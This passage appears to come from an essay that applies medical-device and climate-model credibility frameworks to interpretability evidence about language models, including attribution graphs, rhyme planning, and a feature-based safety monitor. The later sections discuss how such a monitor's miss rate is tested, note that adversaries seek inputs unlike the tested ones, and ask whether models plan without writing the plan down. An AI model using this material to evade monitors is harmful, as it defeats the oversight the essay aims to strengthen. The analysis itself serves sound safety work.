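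As with the "DAG" graph, the sentence "this graph explains why the model refused" could be a claim about the effect of changing certain features or about the steps the network actually took. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by saying which claim their evidence supports.

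## Deciding how much evidence a given use requires

After researchers state which claim about a network their evidence supports, someone still has to decide whether that evidence is enough to act on. An attribution graph that is good enough for choosing the next experiment may be far too weak to justify releasing a model. Engineers who use simulations in place of physical tests face the same kind of decision, and medical device designers have a published procedure for making it.

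### Adequacy for purpose

In 2020 the philosopher of science Wendy Parker defended an adequacy-for-purpose view of models. As Schmidt and colleagues summarise it, a model has value only if it suits a particular task and context, and abstract measures of accuracy are not enough to judge whether it does.

Which surrogate is better can depend on what it is used for. Suppose one weather emulator always predicts temperatures 3°C too high, while another makes errors, typically of 1°C, that are unrelated from day to day. The noisy emulator is more accurate on average and much better at predicting frost. But the biased emulator predicts exactly how much warmer tomorrow will be than today, because its errors cancel, while the noisy emulator's typical error for that difference is $\sqrt2\approx1.4$°C.

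People who apply this idea also have to decide how sure they need to be that a model is adequate, which depends on what would happen if they were wrong.

### The procedure for medical devices

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation*, a standard for judging simulations of medical devices. Verification checks that the software solves the model's equations correctly, and validation compares the results with the real world. According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, the standard's main principle is that a model's credibility should be in proportion to the risk of relying on it.

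The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on V&V 40 in its final guidance of November 2023, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. Pathmanathan (2024), a scientist at the agency, explained its nine steps in an FDA webinar of the same name:

1. State the question of interest. It should be about the real world and reasonably narrow, such as whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. "Is the device safe?" is too broad.
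2. State the context of use, meaning what the simulation will predict and what other evidence will help to answer the question.
3. Rate the model risk.
4. Choose which kinds of evidence to collect about the model.
5. Set a goal for each aspect of that evidence, according to the risk.
6. Explain in advance why meeting these goals would be enough.
7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the results are enough.
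9. Write a report on the model's credibility.

Model risk has two parts. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with other evidence. It is high if the simulation is the only evidence and lower if the manufacturer also has animal or laboratory tests. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer could do, from a minor inconvenience to death. The manufacturer places the two ratings on a grid to get the overall risk. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* points out that the consequence does not depend on the context of use. Adding laboratory tests can therefore reduce the model risk by lowering the model's influence, but it does not make a broken heart valve less dangerous.

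The goals come from graded scales. For the number of physical samples in a validation test, the grades are one sample, several, and enough for statistical conclusions. A medium model risk could justify the middle grade as the goal. The guidance does not set a required level for any type of device, so manufacturers have to settle it with the agency case by case.

The final decision also involves judgement. If a model misses some of its goals, the manufacturer can still argue that it is adequate. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* notes that such decisions are often subjective even when engineers have measured the uncertainties rigorously. Stating in advance how much evidence would be enough makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results. Pathmanathan recommends showing the plan to the agency before starting.

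The 2018 edition of V&V 40 is still current. In 2026 ASME added a technical report with a worked example, the tibial tray of an artificial knee. Neither V&V 40 nor the 2023 guidance covers a transcoder, because both apply to models based on physics or other first principles. The guidance explicitly excludes standalone machine learning. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a similar procedure for AI models that support applications for new drugs. Orrick's *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models* (2025) lists its seven steps, which again start with the question, the context of use and the risk. The proposal was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026).

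### One simulation of a rib plate, used in two ways

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applied V&V 40 to a titanium plate that surgeons attach to a broken rib. The standard laboratory test bends the plate between four rollers and records the force. Park and Lee simulated this test and considered two uses for the simulation.

If a manufacturer added screw holes to the plate and relied on the simulation alone to show that it was no weaker, the model's influence would be high. The influence would be medium if the manufacturer introduced plates already curved to fit a rib, tested them in the laboratory, and submitted the simulation as supporting evidence. Park and Lee rated the consequence as medium in both cases because a plate that fails could injure the patient or require another operation. They required the simulation to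 be within 5% of the measurements for the additional holes and within 10% for the curved plates.

They planned their checks for the riskier use and applied them to both uses. Even so, they did not aim for the top grade on everything. Their plan called for several samples, though not a statistically meaningful number, and only one test condition. They bent five flat plates with eight holes, and one slipped, which left four. To estimate the uncertainty in the simulation, they ran it 30 times with slightly different values for the titanium's stiffness and the rollers' positions.

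| Output | Measured | Simulated | Difference | Error relative to the uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bending stiffness (N/mm) | 57.65 | 58.90 | +2.2% | 0.69 |
| Force at which the plate yields (N) | 111.0 | 114.2 | +2.8% | 0.87 |
| Structural stiffness (N mm²) | 109,452 | 111,840 | +2.2% | 0.69 |
| Bending strength (N mm) | 888 | 913 | +2.8% | 1.18 |
| Force at 10 mm of bending (N) | 143.3 | 136.5 | −4.7% | 2.25 |

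A value above 1 in the last column means the error is larger than the estimated uncertainties can explain at 95% confidence. Two of the five outputs have such errors, but Park and Lee accepted the model because every difference was below 5%.

This is reasonable because the uncertainty test is a poor standard on its own. Less precise measurements would widen the range and make the test easier to pass. The test also depends on how engineers estimate the uncertainty. Bending strength here is the yield force multiplied by 8 mm, so the two have the same percentage error. Strength fails the test only because Park and Lee gave its measurement a proportionally smaller uncertainty than that of the force.

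A more serious weakness is how Park and Lee chose the coefficient of friction between the plate and the rollers. They tried values from 0.05 to 0.3 and settled on 0.1 because it best matched the measurements. With 0.05, the simulated force at 10 mm would have been 9% too low, and with 0.2, the yield force would have been 7% too high. Both errors exceed the 5% limit. The FDA describes validation as testing a model against data independent of the data used to generate it. Part of this agreement comes from tuning, so that part does not count as validation under that description.

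The simulation then predicted that more holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%. Park and Lee had no measurements of plates with more holes, and agreement within 5% on one design cannot establish a difference of 0.2% between two designs. The prediction could still be accurate, because an error in the friction would probably affect both designs similarly and mostly cancel, like the constant error of the biased weather emulator. To check this, someone would have to bend at least one plate with a different number of holes. Park and Lee acknowledge that such tests would add to the evidence.

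### A checklist for climate emulators

Schmidt and colleagues offer developers of climate emulators a checklist with a similar starting point. Developers should define the problem and suitable measures of success, explain why the problem needs an emulator, show what the emulator adds to existing data, and say when it should not be trusted. They should also publish the data, code and trained model. The checklist has no step for rating the consequences of an error, so developers cannot use it to decide how much testing is enough.

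Schmidt and colleagues checked whether emulators were reaching users by looking at all 60 papers that had cited the original ACE2 paper by 15 June 2026. ACE2 is the atmosphere emulator that, in one version, wrongly predicted that the land would cool as the sea warmed.

| How the paper used ACE2 | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited it only as background | 33 |
| Compared its performance with that of other models | 12 |
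| Presented a new model | 8 |
| Reviewed the field | 5 |
| Used it to produce new knowledge | 2 |

One of the two applications studied how large waves in the tropical atmosphere affect cyclone formation. In an earlier paper, the same researchers had checked that ACE2 reasonably represents how cyclone formation depends on large-scale conditions. A good score for average global temperature could not have replaced that check, which was specific to their purpose. The other application used very large numbers of emulated years to estimate how often extreme rain and heat occur. The cyclone experiments with FourCastNet suggest that this use needs its own check too, since an emulator can be accurate on ordinary weather and fail on extremes.

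The journal version of ACE2 came out only in 2025, and researchers often compare a model with others before they use it, so the low count does not show that ACE2 is unreliable. But the count does suggest that good benchmark results are not enough to persuade scientists to rely on a surrogate. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the wider gap partly to missing evidence about particular uses and partly to practical obstacles, such as unfamiliar software.

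### From Dallas to Austin

The same steps apply to a finding about a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

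The researchers grouped and labelled the features before testing them in the original network. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the network named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for capitals weakened the features for saying a capital but left the Texas features almost unchanged. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the network answer "Sacramento". Swaps for other places also worked, although some places that were not US states needed a stronger change.

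Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the network's answer, since some effects on other features agree with the graph automatically. But swapping Texas for California does not show how much the network normally relies on Texas. Suppose "Austin" gets a score of 1 through the Texas features and 4 through the shortcut. If researchers remove the Texas features and add the California features at ten times their normal strength, "Sacramento" might score 10 while "Austin" keeps its 4 from the shortcut. The answer would change even though the Texas features had supplied only a fifth of the original score for "Austin". Researchers could measure that share by setting the Texas features to zero without adding anything, which would lower the score for "Austin" from 5 to 4.

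The table uses the four claims from the "DAG" example, which are about the output on one prompt, behaviour across prompts, the effect of an internal change, and the steps the network actually takes.

| Claim | Support | Range of prompts | Needed before a safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network answers "Austin" | Yes | This prompt | A run of the version in use |
| It generally answers such two-step questions correctly | Very little | The Dallas prompt and close variants | Ordinary runs on a large sample of questions like those in use |
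| Replacing "Texas" with another place changes the answer to match | Yes | The Dallas prompt, with several other places | Tests on new questions, with the strength fixed in advance and random changes for comparison |
| The network reaches "Austin" through "Texas" | In part, alongside a shortcut | The Dallas prompt | A measure of each route's share, including any through attention or error nodes |

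The Texas example has no bearing on safety, but a company might want to use the same kind of internal step where safety matters. Suppose it wants to catch requests that describe a dangerous chemical without naming it. It builds a monitor that looks for features of the chemical inside the network, just as features for Texas appear when the prompt mentions only Dallas. The company then needs to know whether the monitor catches such requests. An accurate graph for one of them would not show this, because on other requests the network might use a shortcut that never activates the features.

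The consequence of a missed request could be severe, but the monitor's influence depends on its role. If it only sends additional requests to human reviewers, on top of the company's existing filters, the company might accept a monitor that misses up to 10% of the requests it should catch. The company could show this with 95% confidence by testing the monitor on 29 such requests, chosen at random, and finding no misses, since $0.9^{29}\approx0.047$. If the monitor is to replace the filters, the company might require a miss rate below 0.1%, which would take 2,995 requests without a miss. These figures assume that the test requests resemble the real ones, but someone trying to get past the monitor will look for requests unlike those tested.

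### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence that Haiku plans rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the likely last word changed, but only if they did this at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed words in the middle of the line to suit "habit", as one would expect if the model writes towards a word it has already chosen.

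In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

*Planning or Improvisation* (Jacopin, September 2026) tested how far this result extends. It used four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and publicly available cross-layer transcoders, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. As in Haiku, the intervention worked at only one position in the prompt, but that position was never the line break. In six combinations it was the last token, immediately before the rhyming word, and in the seventh it was one token earlier. The injected word's probability reached 48% and 85% in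 two combinations and stayed below 1% in the other five.

An effect at that position can occur without a plan. If researchers push a model towards "around" just before it chooses a word, "around" becomes more likely whether or not the model had planned anything. Jacopin found that random features also tended to have their largest effect there, though that effect was much smaller.

These prompts left only one word to write, so Jacopin also let the models write a whole line after intervening at the line break. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the intervention did not redirect the rhymes at the end. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the original poem.

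In the first count, lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, a small apparent effect. But 34 of those 38 contained the injected word earlier in the line. When lines like these are excluded, the count falls from 20 before the intervention to 4 after it. A researcher who used only the first count could have reported weak evidence of planning when the intervention had merely inserted a word.

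Jacopin's last test did not use a transcoder, so a bad transcoder could not explain the result. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin copied the network's entire internal state at every layer from one poem to the other at the line break. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected an effect in as few as 1.4% of lines, but it covered only Gemma 2 2B.

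Jacopin concludes that the features at the line break were "not recovered", which is weaker than saying that the original finding is false. The open models are probably at least a hundred times smaller than Haiku, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found the weakest signs of planning in the smallest models. The methods also differed. Lindsey and colleagues traced a completed rhyme back to the features that led to it, while Jacopin searched for features whose output vectors promote rhyming words. That search would have missed a plan in some other form.

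A different method also provides evidence for planning in Claude. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment with a natural language autoencoder, which translates an internal state into English and back. Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the state at the line break and applied the resulting difference to the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

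| Claim | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open models up to 2.6 billion parameters | Needed before a safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network completes a given poem with a rhyme | Yes, in the examples | Yes, on some of the poems | A run of the version in use |
| It generally rhymes | The examples suggest so | Only with special prompts, and at best 78% of the time | A large sample of the tasks that matter |
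| Changing its state at the line break changes the rhyme | Yes, in 70% of cases across 25 poems | No detectable effect on a handful of poems | Tests on the model and tasks in question, with a count that the injected word cannot inflate |
| It chooses the rhyme early and writes towards it | Supported for some poems, with features found in about half | No sign of it, but a plan in another form is possible | Agreement between methods that do not share a transcoder, and tests of rival explanations |

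How much this evidence can support depends on which mistake would do more harm. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to check a model for plans that it does not write down. The Haiku result is a good reason to check, because one convincing example refutes the idea that language models never plan ahead. If the developer's own model turns out not to plan, the check will have wasted some time.

Now suppose the developer wants to drop an existing safeguard because researchers found no planning. Jacopin's results would be a poor reason to do this for a large model. The experiments were careful and used thousands of lines, but they covered small models and short poems, and the large model would be doing other things. In the terms of the earlier section on range, most of the application domain would be outside the validation domain.

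### Acting on partial evidence

Developers will keep releasing models whether or not anyone can fully explain them, so refusing to use partial evidence often means deciding with less evidence. The medical-device procedure makes room for partial evidence by giving a weaker model a smaller role. Park and Lee's simulation rested on only four usable specimens, but it could reasonably support laboratory tests of the curved plates. An attribution graph could similarly help researchers choose which behaviours to test, or give a reviewer a reason to look more closely at an answer. If the graph is misleading, the main harm is some wasted work.

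Partial evidence can also improve a decision that rests mainly on something else. Suppose a company's filters catch 90% of dangerous requests and a monitor based on internal features catches half. If the two fail independently, together they miss 5%. But if the monitor catches only requests that the filters would have caught anyway, the company still misses 10%. Before assuming that the monitor helps, the company has to test it on dangerous requests that the filters missed.

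That test may go badly, because a surrogate can be least informative on the unusual inputs that matter most. The scrambled request for password-stealing software was such a case. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as estimates of how common those mechanisms are. A safety team that judged the method by the Dallas example would expect too much of it.

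The company might also underrate its monitor's influence because a person makes the final decision. IntuitionLabs notes in its summary of the FDA draft that a human's ability to overrule a model does not by itself make the risk low. A reviewer who sees only the requests that the monitor flags cannot catch the ones it misses.

Another objection is that the comparison with medical devices makes interpretability look better than it is. Engineers know the equations for bending metal, and a laboratory test can measure the force that the simulation predicts. Researchers can't measure a network's "actual steps" that way, and even the Dallas experiment, which Šekrst and Geld call the best available standard, changed the transcoder's features. Šekrst and Geld also note that making such a graph takes a lot of human work for each prompt, so it would be hard to collect enough of them to cover a system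 that people use billions of times a day.

These objections matter little when researchers use a graph to find problems that they can then confirm in the network. They are serious when a developer treats the absence of a problem in the graph as a reason to remove a safeguard, because a missed mechanism would then lead directly to harm. For that use, the developer would need to set a maximum miss rate in advance and plant known problems in test networks to measure how often the method misses them. Even a good result would apply only to problems similar to the planted ones.
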